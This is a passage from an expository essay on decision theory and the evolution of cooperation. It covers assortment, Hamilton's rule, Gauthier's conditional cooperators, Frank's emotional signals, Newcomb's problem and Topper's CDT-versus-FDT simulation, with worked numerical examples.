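| Below 0.25 | Defection takes over from any mixed population |
| 0.4 | Cooperation takes over if more than 80% cooperate at the start |
| 0.5 | Cooperation takes over if more than 60% cooperate at the start |
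| 0.6 | Cooperation takes over if more than 30% cooperate at the start |
| Above 0.67 | Cooperation takes over from any mixed population |

The starting point matters because defecting against a cooperator gains little. When cooperators are common, a little assortment is therefore enough to make up for what they lose by cooperating.

Assortment can also change as the population changes. In another of Skyrms's models, cooperators recognise one another without error. Individuals first meet at random, and two cooperators who meet play the game together. Everyone else returns to a pool and pairs at random with somebody from it. A share p of the cooperators find each other at the first stage, which leaves p(1 − p) cooperators and 1 − p defectors in the pool. Cooperators then make up p/(1 + p) of the pool, so

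P(C | C) = p + (1 − p) × p/(1 + p) = 2p/(1 + p)

P(C | D) = p/(1 + p).

The fitness of cooperators is 1.8p/(1 + p) and that of defectors is (0.6 + p)/(1 + p). Cooperators are fitter only if 0.8p > 0.6, so more than 75% of the population must already be cooperating. If only 10% cooperate, the difference between the two probabilities is 0.09, because a cooperator seldom meets another one at the first stage. So even perfect recognition of cooperators would not help a few of them spread among defectors in this model, and mistakes and mimicry would make it harder for them to spread.

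### Ratifiability in populations

Biologists call a strategy evolutionarily stable if a population that has adopted it would resist invasion by any rare alternative. John Maynard Smith introduced the idea in 1972, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory*. The usual test first compares how well the rare strategy and the common one each do against the common one. Cooperation is unstable by that test because a defector gets 1 against a cooperator, while another cooperator gets only 0.9.

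The usual test assumes random pairing, so it gives the wrong answer in the model with recognition. When nearly everyone cooperates, about as many cooperators as defectors are left in the pool. A defector therefore meets another defector half the time and has a fitness of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. Cooperators have a fitness of 0.9, so defectors cannot invade.

Skyrms replaced the usual test with a variant of Jeffrey's ratifiability, which he had described in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (1990) as an equilibrium concept for individual decisions. We assume that nearly everyone uses a given strategy, rather than that an agent has decided on an act, and check whether the strategy is still fitter than average. If it is fitter in every mixed population close enough to universal use, replicator dynamics will return the population to universal use after a small disturbance. Only defection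 passes this test with random pairing, only cooperation passes with perfect assortment, and both pass in the model with recognition.

The test has to consider populations in which almost everyone uses the strategy, because a defector's chance of meeting a cooperator is undefined when there are no defectors. An agent who is certain that she will smoke has the same difficulty working out the evidential value of abstaining.

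However, the two versions of ratifiability treat correlation differently. In Jeffrey's version, assuming that the agent has decided removes the correlation. But in a population where nearly everyone cooperates, the few defectors may still meet each other unusually often. Universal cooperation can therefore be ratifiable for a population even though defecting is the only ratifiable act for an individual in the same game.

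### Hamilton's rule

The condition for cooperation to spread is simpler if cooperating always costs the cooperator the same amount and always gives its partner the same benefit. Individuals then have these fitnesses:

F(cooperate) = base − cost + P(C | C) × benefit

F(defect) = base + P(C | D) × benefit

Cooperators are fitter if

[P(C | C) − P(C | D)] × benefit > cost.

Skyrms derives this by starting from random pairing. Cooperators and defectors then have the same chance P(C) of receiving the benefit, so cooperators' fitness is lower by exactly the cost. Assortment raises the fitness of cooperators by [P(C | C) − P(C)] × benefit and lowers that of defectors by [P(D | D) − P(D)] × benefit. Cooperation spreads if the two changes together exceed the cost. Since P(D | D) − P(D) equals P(C) − P(C | D), P(C) cancels when they are added, leaving the condition above.

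For example, suppose that 40% of a population cooperate, and that cooperating lowers an individual's fitness by 1 and raises its partner's by 3. With random pairing, cooperators' average fitness would be 1 lower than defectors'. Suppose instead that 70% of cooperators and 20% of defectors have cooperating partners. Compared with random pairing, this adds (0.7 − 0.4) × 3 = 0.9 to cooperators' average fitness and subtracts (0.4 − 0.2) × 3 = 0.6 from defectors', so cooperators' average fitness is now 0.9 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.5 higher.

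This condition is Hamilton's rule, which the biologist W. D. Hamilton published in 1964. It is usually written rb > c, where b is the benefit, c is the cost and r is relatedness. Okasha and Martens (2016), in *Hamilton's Rule, Inclusive Fitness Maximization, and the Goal of Individual Behaviour*, explain that early writers often defined r by family trees, which gives 1/2 for full siblings and 1/4 for grandchildren. The more general statistical definition is P(C | C) − P(C | D). When r is 1/2, a tendency to help full siblings spreads if the benefit is more than twice the cost.

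Hamilton's rule has the same form as the condition under which EDT recommends one-boxing:

| Evolving population | Newcomb's problem under EDT |
|---|---|
| Cost of cooperating | Small prize, s |
| Benefit from a cooperating partner | Large prize, L |
| r, calculated from how often strategies meet | h, calculated from the agent's degrees of belief |
| Cooperation spreads if r > cost/benefit | One-boxing is better if h > s/L |

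But in a population, every meeting between a cooperator and a defector involves one of each, so cooperators and defectors must have the same total number of these mixed meetings. A predictor faces no such constraint and may predict one-boxing for far more people than actually one-box.

The match also depends on costs and benefits that simply add up, as the two prizes do in Newcomb's problem. Okasha and Martens show that the change in the share of cooperators over one generation is then

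(rb − c) × p(1 − p) / average fitness.

If r stays constant, the direction of change does not depend on how common cooperators are.

Costs and benefits are not additive in Skyrms's prisoner's dilemma. Two defectors get 0.6 each. If one switches to cooperating, it loses 0.6 and its partner gains 0.4, so by Hamilton's rule cooperation could not spread even with an r of 1. Yet cooperation takes over when assortment is perfect, because two cooperators get 0.9 each, which is 0.5 more than they would get if the separate effects were additive.

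Biologists can make the rule hold here too by defining costs and benefits as coefficients in a statistical model of fitness. Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, compares the resulting rule to the statement that a candidate wins a US presidential election by winning more than 269 votes in the electoral college. The rule is always true and helps to classify explanations, but it predicts nothing, because anyone with enough information to calculate the coefficients exactly could already calculate the evolutionary change.

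### Whether like does meet like

So far we have assumed that individuals with the same strategy tend to meet. Hamilton's calculations do not depend on why they do. Relatives may stay near their birthplace, cooperators may recognise each other, or one gene may affect both cooperation and the choice of habitat. But Birch adds that the cause can affect how stable cooperation is, so anyone who cites positive relatedness to explain cooperation should also explain where the relatedness comes from.

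D'Arms and colleagues doubt that we can take positive assortment for granted, and they show how much depends on it in another game that Skyrms studied. Two players each demand a share of a cake without knowing what the other will demand. If the demands add up to no more than the whole cake, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise they get nothing. Modest players demand a third, fair players demand half, and greedy players demand two thirds. With random pairing, many starting populations end up with only fair players, but many others end up half modest and half greedy. Skyrms found that this second outcome virtually disappears if e is 0.2 or more for every strategy, and suggested that the result might begin to explain our concept of justice.

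But greedy players have no reason to seek each other out, since they get nothing when they meet, and neither do modest players, who get a third whomever they meet. D'Arms and colleagues therefore ran simulations in which only fair players sought out their own kind, with e again at 0.2. The mixture of modest and greedy players was once more a stable outcome.

We can see why by asking whether a few fair players could invade that mixture. If e is the same for everyone, greedy players meet each other more often than before, and the mixture shifts until half of their partners are again modest. A fair player then meets a modest player with probability 1/2 and another fair player with probability e. It gets 1/2 × (1/2 + e) on average, which exceeds the others' 1/3 if e is above 1/6. If only fair players assort, half the population stays modest, but fair players meet modest ones less often because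 they meet each other more. They then get 1/2 × [e + (1 − e)/2] on average, which exceeds 1/3 only if e is above 1/3. An e of 0.2 is therefore enough for fair players to invade in the first case but not in the second.

D'Arms and colleagues also let greedy players avoid each other by setting their e to −0.2. The set of starting populations that led to the mixture grew by about 67%. When they added a penalty for being selective about partners, it grew by roughly another 13%.

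The same worry applies to the prisoner's dilemma. Defectors would also rather meet cooperators, who give them a payoff of 1 instead of 0.6. Each additional meeting between a defector and a cooperator lowers P(C | C) and raises P(C | D), so the amount of assortment depends on whether cooperators are better at avoiding defectors than defectors are at finding them.

Skyrms wanted his account of fair division to cover culture and deliberation as well as genes. D'Arms and colleagues accept that some positive assortment is likely when children learn strategies from their parents or copy people nearby. They see much less reason to expect it when players choose strategies by working out which will get them the most. Among people who mostly demand a third of the cake, for example, a player who reasons well will demand two thirds rather than copy them. In *Reply to critics* (1999), Skyrms defended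 replicator dynamics as a model of cultural evolution by imitation. That supports using the model for customs that people copy, but positive assortment among people who reason independently would need a separate explanation.

### From natural selection to rational choice

Skyrms has defended a version of CDT for people who deliberate, and he did not conclude that EDT is the right theory of rational choice. He held that correlation calls for different theories in evolution and in rational choice. In evolution, we want to know which strategy will become more common, and that depends on its average fitness, whatever the source of the correlation. A person making a decision wants to know what she should do given her beliefs, and that might depend on causes.

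We can illustrate the difference with two nesting sites of equal size. Each individual has a base fitness of 1. Cooperating lowers its fitness by 1, and having a cooperating partner raises it by 3. Individuals pair at random within their own site, but 80% of those at the first site cooperate and only 20% of those at the second.

| | Cooperators' fitness | Defectors' fitness |
|---|---|---|
| First site | 2.4 | 3.4 |
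| Second site | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Average over both sites | 2.04 | 1.96 |

Defectors do better at each site, but cooperators do better overall because most of them live at the first one. Here r is 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36, which is above the cost-benefit ratio of 1/3, so cooperation becomes more common in the whole population. It will keep spreading only if something restores the uneven mixture each generation. If offspring stay where they were born, defectors will take over both sites.

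A person who faced these payoffs and knew her site would defect under both EDT and CDT, because her site screens off the correlation. EDT would recommend cooperating only if she did not know her site. Natural selection does not adjust for what an individual could find out, so the success of cooperators here does not show that an informed follower of EDT would cooperate. It also does not show that switching to cooperation would help any individual, since a defector that switched would lose 1 at any site.

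The philosopher Elliott Sober drew a more general contrast in 1998. Biologists often predict which trait will evolve by asking which trait a rational individual would choose if it wanted to maximise its fitness. Sober called this the heuristic of personification. According to the article's abstract on PhilArchive, the heuristic gives the wrong answer in three contexts, all drawn from discussions of altruism and the prisoner's dilemma. D'Arms and colleagues report Sober's point that cooperation can evolve in a prisoner's dilemma played only once if cooperators tend to meet each other, although defecting is still the rational act.

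This argument assumes that a rational player chooses the dominant act, and Sober acknowledged that some decision theories reject that principle. An evidentialist can reply that the heuristic works if the imagined individual follows EDT and knows only how often each strategy meets the others. Whether the case shows a difference between evolution and rationality therefore depends on which decision theory is correct. For the same reason, the evolution of cooperation cannot be used to determine which theory is correct.

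Hamilton's own description of cooperation is closer to CDT. He defined an individual's inclusive fitness as its fitness without the effects of its neighbours' behaviour, plus the effects of its own behaviour on its neighbours, each multiplied by relatedness. In the game with a fixed cost and benefit, cooperating adds rb − c to inclusive fitness and defecting adds nothing, whatever the partner does. An individual that acted to cause the greatest inclusive fitness would therefore cooperate exactly when rb > c, without treating its own act as evidence about its partner.

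Martens (2019), in *Hamilton meets causal decision theory*, develops this comparison. Biologists can also calculate how altruism evolves by counting the offspring each individual has, including those it owes to its neighbours' help. This "direct fitness" method is mathematically equivalent to Hamilton's. Martens argues that its causal interpretation is ambiguous, and that only inclusive fitness, which is structured like Stalnaker's causal theory, clearly separates the causes involved. Birch draws a related distinction between the general form of Hamilton's rule, which is a statistical statement about a population, and inclusive fitness as Hamilton defined it, which depends on what an individual causes.

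An individual that cooperates with its relatives behaves like a follower of EDT who cares only about her own payoff, and also like a follower of CDT who cares about her relatives' payoffs in proportion to r. We cannot tell from its behaviour alone which description is right. Natural selection could have produced cooperation by giving animals or people some concern for their relatives, without affecting how they reason about evidence.

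However, it is easy to count the same benefit twice when we add concern for the partner. A common shortcut adds r times the partner's whole payoff to the individual's own. Okasha and Martens show that this is harmless if costs and benefits add up, because it leaves the difference between cooperating and defecting at rb − c. Skyrms's 2002 article has an example in which it goes wrong. A cooperator gets 3 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, while a defector gets 7 against a cooperator and 2 against another defector. If the players are clones, r is 1, and the shortcut gives these payoffs:

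| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 + 3 = 6 | 1 + 7 = 8 |
| Defect | 7 + 1 = 8 | 2 + 2 = 4 |

Clones always meet their own kind, so cooperators get 3, defectors get 2, and cooperation takes over. Without this pairing, we would expect the population to contain both kinds, because defecting now looks better against a cooperator and cooperating looks better against a defector.

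Okasha and Martens describe another way of changing the payoffs, which the biologist Alan Grafen proposed in 1979 and the economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull later discussed. If V(i, j) is the payoff from doing i when the partner does j, the individual maximises

r × V(i, i) + (1 − r) × V(i, j).

The first part is the payoff the individual would get if its partner did the same as it does, and the second is the payoff it actually gets, given what its partner does. We can call such preferences partly Kantian, since they give some weight to what would happen if the partner acted in the same way.

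These preferences give the right result for the clones, because only V(i, i) counts when r is 1. They also fit Skyrms's prisoner's dilemma. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 0.9 and defecting is worth 0.6r + (1 − r) = 1 − 0.4r, so cooperating is better if r is above 0.25. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 0.9r and defecting is worth 0.6, so cooperating is better if r is above 0.67. These thresholds are the same as in the replicator dynamics. Below 0.25 defecting is always better, above 0.67 cooperating is always better, and in between each player does best by doing what the other does. A follower of CDT with partly Kantian preferences can therefore behave in the way assortment would favour, even when costs and benefits are not additive.

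Newcomb's problem is harder to redescribe in this way. Leaving the $1,000 helps nobody else, so an agent who cares about other people has no extra reason to one-box. She might have a partly Kantian preference for the act that would pay best if the forecast matched it, but the problem requires her to care only about the money.

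## Natural selection when others can read an agent's disposition

Cooperators can do better than defectors even if everyone meets at random, as long as people can tell something about a partner before they act. Someone inclined to cooperate may look or sound different from someone who isn't. Others notice, predict what she will do and decide whether to cooperate with her, so her disposition benefits her before she acts.

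Selection when others can read an agent's disposition is closer to Newcomb's problem than assortment is, because the disposition causes the prediction. If someone's disposition changed, others would treat her differently, so the disposition effect Δ is above zero. Under assortment, a defector at one of the two nesting sites would have gained nothing by becoming a cooperator.

The philosopher David Gauthier based an argument about rational choice on this mechanism. *The Incompleat Egoist* (Gauthier 1983) describes an egoist who always picks the act that is best for himself, given what he expects others to do. Two egoists in a prisoner's dilemma both defect, and each can say that he made the best of a situation the other created. Gauthier answered that an egoist's way of choosing affects which situations he gets into. A conditional cooperator cooperates if she expects her partner to cooperate,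 and otherwise defects. Two conditional cooperators who can read each other will therefore cooperate, while an egoist whom others can read never gets the opportunity for mutual cooperation.

The argument holds even when reputation plays no role. Suppose a woman knows she will face only one such dilemma in her life, and that she and her partner can reliably read each other's dispositions. If her partner is a conditional cooperator, she does better by being one too. If her partner is an egoist, she will notice and defect, so she loses nothing. Gauthier concluded that a rational egoist would, if he could, choose to stop being an egoist and become a conditional cooperator.

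One objection is that the egoist should only pretend to change. Gauthier conceded that pretending is sometimes the best policy, but thought that it often isn't, because other people may see through it or keeping it up may be too great a strain.

### How readable an agent must be

In practice, a conditional cooperator may fail to recognise another one, or may mistakenly trust a defector. Gauthier accepted that the value of her disposition therefore depends on how well people recognise each other and on how many cooperators there are. We can make this exact with a model like the one in his later book *Morals by Agreement*.

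A defector gets 1 against a partner who cooperates, and that partner gets 0. Mutual cooperation pays each player 2/3 and mutual defection 1/3. Let r be the share of conditional cooperators in the population. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability p, and otherwise both defect. When one of them meets a defector, she wrongly trusts him with probability q. The average payoffs are

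F(conditional cooperator) = 1/3 + rp × 1/3 − (1 − r)q × 1/3

F(defector) = 1/3 + rq × 2/3.

Conditional cooperators do better when rp > q + rq, which rearranges to

p/q > 1 + 1/r.

| Share of conditional cooperators | p/q must exceed | If p is 0.9, q must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.1 | 0.43 |
| 50% | 3 | 0.30 |
| 10% | 11 | 0.08 |
| 1% | 101 | 0.009 |

A rare cooperator has to be very good at spotting defectors, because most of the agents she meets are defectors. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.1, conditional cooperators lose ground when they make up less than 12.5% of the population and gain ground when they make up more. The p/q ratio they need also depends on the payoffs. In a game from Gauthier's lecture, mutual cooperation pays $2 each and mutual defection $1, while a defector who meets a cooperator takes $3 from her. Trusting a defector is so expensive in this game that p/q has to be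 above 6 when conditional cooperators make up half the population.

The condition resembles the one for Newcomb's problem. A conditional cooperator's partner cooperates with probability rp and a defector's partner with probability rq, so Δ is r(p − q). A partner's cooperation raises an agent's payoff by 2/3, and her own cooperation lowers it by 1/3. Unlike a one-boxer, who always gives up the small prize, a conditional cooperator gives up the 1/3 only when she trusts her partner. If p is 0.9, q is 0.1 and half the population are conditional cooperators (r = 0.5), Δ is 0.4, so her disposition gains her an average of 0.4 × 2/3 ≈ 0.27 per meeting. She cooperates in half of her meetings, so she loses an average of 0.5 × 1/3 ≈ 0.17.

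The model ignores cases in which one conditional cooperator trusts another who does not trust her. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, added such accidental exploitation to Gauthier's argument. Including these cases changes little with the payoffs used here. If each player independently recognises a fellow cooperator 90% of the time, two conditional cooperators both cooperate in 81% of their meetings, and exactly one cooperates in another 18%. In that 18%, their average payoff is 1/2, more than they get if both defect. The condition stays the same if p stands for one player's chance of recognising the other, here 0.9.

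People who have only talked for half an hour probably do not meet this condition. In the pooled experiments on forecasting cooperation, strangers expected cooperation from at best about 60% of cooperators and 40% of defectors. This ratio is 1.5, but the formula requires more than 2 even when almost everyone cooperates.

Groups can judge dispositions more accurately than individuals can. Spiekermann (2007), in *Translucency, assortation, and information pooling*, modelled one-shot dilemmas in which people can imperfectly recognise each other's strategies and cooperators can make it more likely that they play with their own kind. Weak recognition was enough if the cooperators could pool what they knew. For example, if 11 people who would each accept 60% of cooperators and 40% of defectors judge a newcomer independently and go by the majority, they accept 75% of cooperators and 25% of defectors.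 That ratio is just above 3, which is enough when half the population cooperates. In practice, people who watch the same conversation would tend to make the same mistakes, so the group would need more than 11 members.

Gauthier's argument has other problems as an account of rational choice. Franssen objects that it applies only to a single actor who enters a population that follows simple rules and is not rational, because otherwise r would depend on what everyone else decides to become. *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (2010) notes that Gauthier gives no mechanism by which people would acquire the disposition. Neither point counts against an evolutionary version, in which individuals inherit or copy their dispositions, the previous generation determines r, and a disposition spreads if its carriers do well. But the evolutionary version does not support Gauthier's claim that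 becoming a conditional cooperator is rational.

### Emotions as signals

Others can read a disposition only if it leaves some outward trace. The economist Robert Frank, who took part in one of the forecasting experiments, suggested that emotions provide it. A blush can reveal a lie and embarrass the liar, but Frank argued in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (1987) that a person may gain a great deal from being known to blush, because others can trust her. He let tastes vary in his model to study which ones help people commit to acts that will look unattractive when the time comes.

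Frank developed the idea in the book *Passions Within Reason*. According to the summary by Collins (2012), *Robert Frank’s Passions Within Reason*, guilt keeps people from cheating even when they could expect to gain by it, and anger makes them punish a cheat even when doing so does them more harm than good. These emotions change what a person wants to do at the time. If others know this in advance, they will be more willing to deal with her and less willing to cheat her.

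But reading people takes effort, which can leave a population with both cooperators and defectors. Suppose that finding out a partner's disposition for certain reduces a cooperator's payoff by 0.1, and that the payoffs are otherwise the same as before. She can inspect her partner and cooperate only with other cooperators, or skip the inspection and cooperate with everyone.

| Share of cooperators | Cooperator who inspects | Cooperator who trusts everyone | Defector if all cooperators inspect | Defector if all cooperators trust |
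|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.93 |

When between 30% and 70% of the population cooperate, inspecting is worthwhile, and cooperators who inspect do better than defectors, so the share of cooperators grows. Above 70%, defectors are too rare to be worth looking for, so cooperators stop inspecting. Defectors then do better and spread until inspecting is worthwhile again. The population therefore stays at around 70% cooperators. If a cooperator who finds a defector can walk away and look for someone else without any further loss, inspecting is worthwhile even when cooperators are rare, and the stable share of cooperators rises to 85%.

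Mimicry is a harder problem. A defector who can fake a cooperator's blush gets the same treatment as a cooperator without having to cooperate. He does better than she does if faking lowers his payoff by less than cooperating lowers hers. In the earlier example, she cooperates in half of her meetings, which lowers her payoff by an average of 0.17 per meeting. As successful mimics become more common, q approaches p, and the signal stops being useful whatever the value of r.

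So faking a signal has to be difficult or take a lot of resources. Blushing is a good candidate because few people can control it, but natural selection would also favour defectors who could control it. The experiments on small talk suggest that defectors do not reveal themselves when nobody has mentioned a game. This is compatible with Frank's account, because a person who hasn't yet thought of cheating has no guilt to show.

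### Preferences that are seen, unseen or partly seen

Economists study the same mechanism as "indirect evolution". Individuals inherit preferences rather than acts. They choose whatever best satisfies their preferences, but their reproductive success depends on material payoffs, which may not match those preferences. A person who likes to cooperate might choose an act that reduces her material payoff and still have more offspring if others treat her better because of this preference.

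Natural selection favours selfish preferences if nobody can see preferences and people pair at random. A taste for cooperating in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma then changes only its owner's behaviour, and lowers her payoff by 1/3 of a unit each time. If everyone can see preferences perfectly, people with a taste for cooperating only with their own kind can do better than selfish people.

In a strict Nash equilibrium, each player would do worse by being the only one to change her act, as when both players defect in a prisoner's dilemma. Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya found in 2007 that evolution can destabilise such an equilibrium even if players seldom see each other's preferences, provided that what they see is accurate. However, *A note on evolution of preferences* shows that all strict Nash equilibria are stable when the signal players receive about each other's preferences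 is almost uninformative, no matter how often they receive it.

If players see each other's preferences in only 1% of meetings but never misread them, and conditional cooperators defect in all other meetings, then p is 0.01 and q is zero. Conditional cooperators gain slightly from meeting each other and never lose to a defector, so they do better than defectors however rare they are. If players instead receive a signal in every meeting, but it leads them to trust 51% of conditional cooperators and 49% of defectors, the ratio of p to q is only 1.04, and conditional cooperators do worse than defectors at any value of r. Receiving the signal more often doesn't change the ratio, because it raises p and q in the same proportion.

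For natural selection, then, reading a few people accurately is better than reading everyone badly. The opposite can be true for an EDT agent in Newcomb's problem, because she one-boxes with the usual prizes even if the predictor is barely better than chance.

The preferences that evolve need not be very generous. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) compares people who care only about their own payoff with people who care about the total. Selfish people are safe from exploitation but may get stuck in equilibria where the total payoff is lower than it could be. People who want the largest total avoid this problem but may accept a small share of the total. Either preference can therefore lose out, but a combination of the two can overcome both weaknesses.

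### Evolution in Newcomb's problem

In prisoner's dilemmas, a predisposition to help others can produce the same behaviour as a different decision theory. Newcomb's problem has no partner to help, so it is better suited to studying selection on decision rules. *An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem* (Albert and Heiner, 2001) turns the problem into an evolutionary game with two populations, predictors and "predictees", in which one member of each is paired at random. The predictor sees the predictee's type and can tell from it what the predictee will choose.

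Albert and Heiner compare two types of predictee, who calculate expected utility differently. One type uses the Backtracking Principle, which takes into account that others can predict her. She reasons that if she were to choose differently, the predictor would have seen a different type, so she takes one box. The other type uses the Disconnection Principle, which treats the prediction as unrelated to her decision, so she takes two. Albert and Heiner find that evolution favours the Backtracking Principle when agents are predictable. They also give a causal analysis to show that this result needs no unusual assumptions about causation, because an agent's type can affect both the prediction and the choice without the choice affecting the past.

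The condition on Δ applies even when predictors sometimes misread an agent's type. If they identify each type correctly with probability x, Δ is 2x − 1. Assuming that offspring increase in proportion to the prizes, backtrackers who one-box then have more offspring than the other type when x is above 1/2 + s/(2L), which is also the threshold above which EDT recommends one-boxing. Below that threshold they have fewer, but backtrackers who know the predictors are this inaccurate would take both boxes, and the two types would do equally well.

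The qualification "given predictability" matters a lot. Natural selection also favours two-boxers who are hard to read, because a two-boxer whom predictors mistake for a backtracker gets both prizes. One-boxing does better here only because predictors detect the type itself. If they relied on something merely correlated with it, as the predictor who looked at degrees did, Δ would be zero and two-boxing would do better.

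Backtracking therefore differs from EDT, although both lead to one-boxing here. An agent who follows EDT responds to h whether or not her type affects the forecast. Natural selection would favour her one-boxing in front of Albert and Heiner's predictors, but would select against her abstaining in the smoking lesion case.

### Topper's simulation

In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Noah Topper (2020) used a computer simulation to pit agents labelled CDT against agents labelled FDT. Under FDT, an agent chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure wherever it runs. Topper left out EDT, considering it too flawed and unpopular.

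Agents played a game many times in each generation. The program then copied 1% of them, favouring those with high scores, and removed 1%, favouring those with low scores. It also gave 0.1% of them a new type at random.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each agent scored 7 for mutual cooperation, 4 for mutual defection, 10 for exploiting a cooperator and 1 for cooperating with a defector. The 10,000 agents began as equal numbers of FDT agents, unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors, who represented CDT. Before acting, each agent received a signal of its partner's type that was right 90% of the time. FDT agents cooperated when the signal indicated another FDT agent and defected otherwise. In the first generation, the expected average score was 6.8 for FDT agents, 6.1 for defectors and 3.1 for unconditional cooperators. FDT agents came to dominate the population.

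Topper also varied the accuracy of the signal. At 60% or below, FDT agents never found it worthwhile to cooperate and did no better than defectors. At around 65% they won. Gauthier's model explains this fairly well. Topper's payoffs are those of the model above, multiplied by nine and increased by one, so the same condition applies. If the signal is right with probability x, an FDT agent recognises another FDT agent with probability x and mistakes a defector for one with probability (1 − x)/2. The unconditional cooperators soon die out, and when FDT agents are half of the remaining population, x has to be at least three times (1 − x)/2, which means at least 60%.

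When CDT agents started with a large majority, FDT agents took over only if there was mutation. Without it, the ratio of CDT to FDT agents stayed at about nine to one. While FDT agents were rare, they defected too, so they scored the same as CDT agents. Mutation produced both types equally often, which raised the share of the rarer type. According to Topper, FDT agents began cooperating with each other when they made up about half the population. With a 90% accurate signal, cooperation should already be worthwhile when they make up 6%, so the delay seems to come from how the program worked rather than from the payoffs.

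**Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes.** In this version, the agent can see into both boxes before choosing. The predictor puts the large prize in the second box only if it expects that she would leave the small prize after seeing both boxes full. With prizes of 1,000 and 10,000 and a 99% accurate predictor, FDT agents leave the small prize when both boxes are full and average 9,910. CDT agents take everything they see and average 1,100. FDT agents quickly took over the population, even when it began with none of them. With random prizes and accuracies, they quickly dominated in three of six runs.

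An EDT agent would have done as badly as the CDT agents, because she also takes both boxes once she has seen inside them, and the predictor will usually have foreseen this. Selection by a predictor who reads dispositions can therefore disfavour EDT.

In a guessing game, each agent picked a number from 0 to 100, and those closest to two thirds of the average scored highest. Some agents guessed at random. FDT agents assumed that every other FDT agent would guess the same number as they did. Topper had the CDT agents ignore other CDT agents when estimating the average. With equal numbers of each type, the CDT agents guessed 23.68 and the FDT agents guessed 21.05, which was exactly two thirds of the average. The population settled at about 78% FDT and 22% CDT.

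Topper acknowledges that this version of CDT is "perhaps rather shallow". CDT forbids an agent to treat her guess as affecting others' guesses, but she can still have accurate beliefs about the other agents. If she expected other CDT agents to reason as she does, both types would guess 20, which would then be two thirds of the average, and neither would have an advantage.

The prisoner's dilemma result also depends a good deal on how the game was coded. Topper made the CDT agents defect whatever signal they received, so none of them could prefer to cooperate with similar agents. A CDT agent with that preference could have behaved exactly like an FDT agent and scored the same. The program also had no mimics, defectors that send the FDT signal as reliably as FDT agents do. In a population of FDT agents and mimics, the mimics would always score 2.7 more per game, because other agents treat both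 types the same way and only the FDT agents lose points by cooperating. Topper's claim that FDT is safe from invasion holds only for the rival types that the program included.

The simulation shows that an agent can benefit from a disposition that others read, even if the acts it leads to are themselves bad for the agent. The same is true in Gauthier's model, where no agent has a decision theory.

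### The trait that natural selection favours

In these models, a readable disposition to do certain things spreads. The models leave open what must happen inside an agent to produce it. Topper treats the transparent boxes as equivalent to a case by the philosopher Derek Parfit that is closer to ordinary life. A woman is stranded in a desert without money. A driver offers to take her to town if she promises to pay him $1,000 when they arrive. He can tell with 70% accuracy whether she will keep her promise, and he leaves her behind if he thinks she won't. She considers being left there as bad as losing $1,000,000.

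Her expected loss is $700,000 if she would refuse to pay, and 0.3 × $1,000,000 + 0.7 × $1,000 = $300,700 if she would pay. But once she is in town, paying costs her $1,000 and gains her nothing. If she cares only about money, she refuses under CDT, and also under EDT because she already knows that the driver trusted her.

Several traits would lead her to pay, and natural selection could favour any of them if the driver can read it:

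| Trait | Why she pays | Would it also make her one-box? |
|---|---|---|
| Concern for the driver | She wants him to have the money | No |
| Guilt about broken promises | Breaking her word would feel worse than losing $1,000 | Only if she had promised to |
| A habit of keeping commitments | She does not reconsider once she has promised | Only if she had committed herself beforehand |
| A rule such as FDT or backtracking | She treats her decision as settling what the driver saw | Yes, if the predictor reads her reasoning |

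The first two traits are preferences, so a follower of CDT can have either. Her guilt would be part of the outcome, and paying prevents it. She can also have the habit, which CDT would recommend acquiring before she met the driver, and she may later act from it without calculating again.

In people, this kind of selection seems more likely to produce a preference or a habit than a particular way of calculating expected value. Others can reward a trait only if they can detect it, and guilt and anger show in the face and voice. It is harder to imagine how a stranger could tell which probabilities someone uses in her calculations. An emotion can also guide the behaviour of an animal or a child who calculates nothing. Friends who have known someone for years may learn how she reasons, but by then they have a record of what she has done, and she has reason to consider how her next choice will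 affect that record.

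## Repeated choices and predictors that learn from the record

When a predictor relies on a record of the agent's past choices, each new choice is added to it and can change later forecasts. The agent still cannot affect what is in the opaque box now, but she can affect what will be in it next time. CDT can therefore recommend one-boxing for the sake of later rounds.

### When one-boxing pays under CDT

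Suppose the agent faces the same predictor again and again. Let e now stand for the amount by which one-boxing in this round, instead of two-boxing, raises the probability that the predictor will expect one-boxing in the next. Let δ be what a dollar received next round is worth to her today. One-boxing costs her s now and adds e × L to what she can expect next round, which is worth δ × e × L today. Under CDT she therefore one-boxes when

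δ × e > s/L.

If δ is 0.9 and e is 0.2, the left side is 0.18, while the usual payoff ratio is 0.001. She gives up $1,000 for an expected gain worth $180,000. Even a modest predictor would produce an e of 0.2 if it forecast a repeat of her last choice 60% of the time and the opposite choice 40% of the time.

If she values all rounds equally but is unsure whether there will be another one, the probability of another round replaces δ. With the usual prizes and an e of 0.2, CDT recommends one-boxing if that probability is above 0.5%. Neal's condition that she plays only once matters so much because CDT recommends taking both boxes only if she is almost certain that nobody will use her choice to predict her again.

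Repetition alone does not make one-boxing rational under CDT, because e measures a causal effect rather than a correlation. If the predictor bases every forecast on the agent's education alone, her choices never change its forecasts, and under CDT she takes both boxes in every round, however long the series lasts.

EDT counts the same future gains but also treats her choice as evidence about the current forecast. If we ignore any evidence her choice provides about her own later choices, she one-boxes under EDT when h + δe > s/L. If the predictor uses only her record, and she remembers that record, h is zero and the two theories agree.

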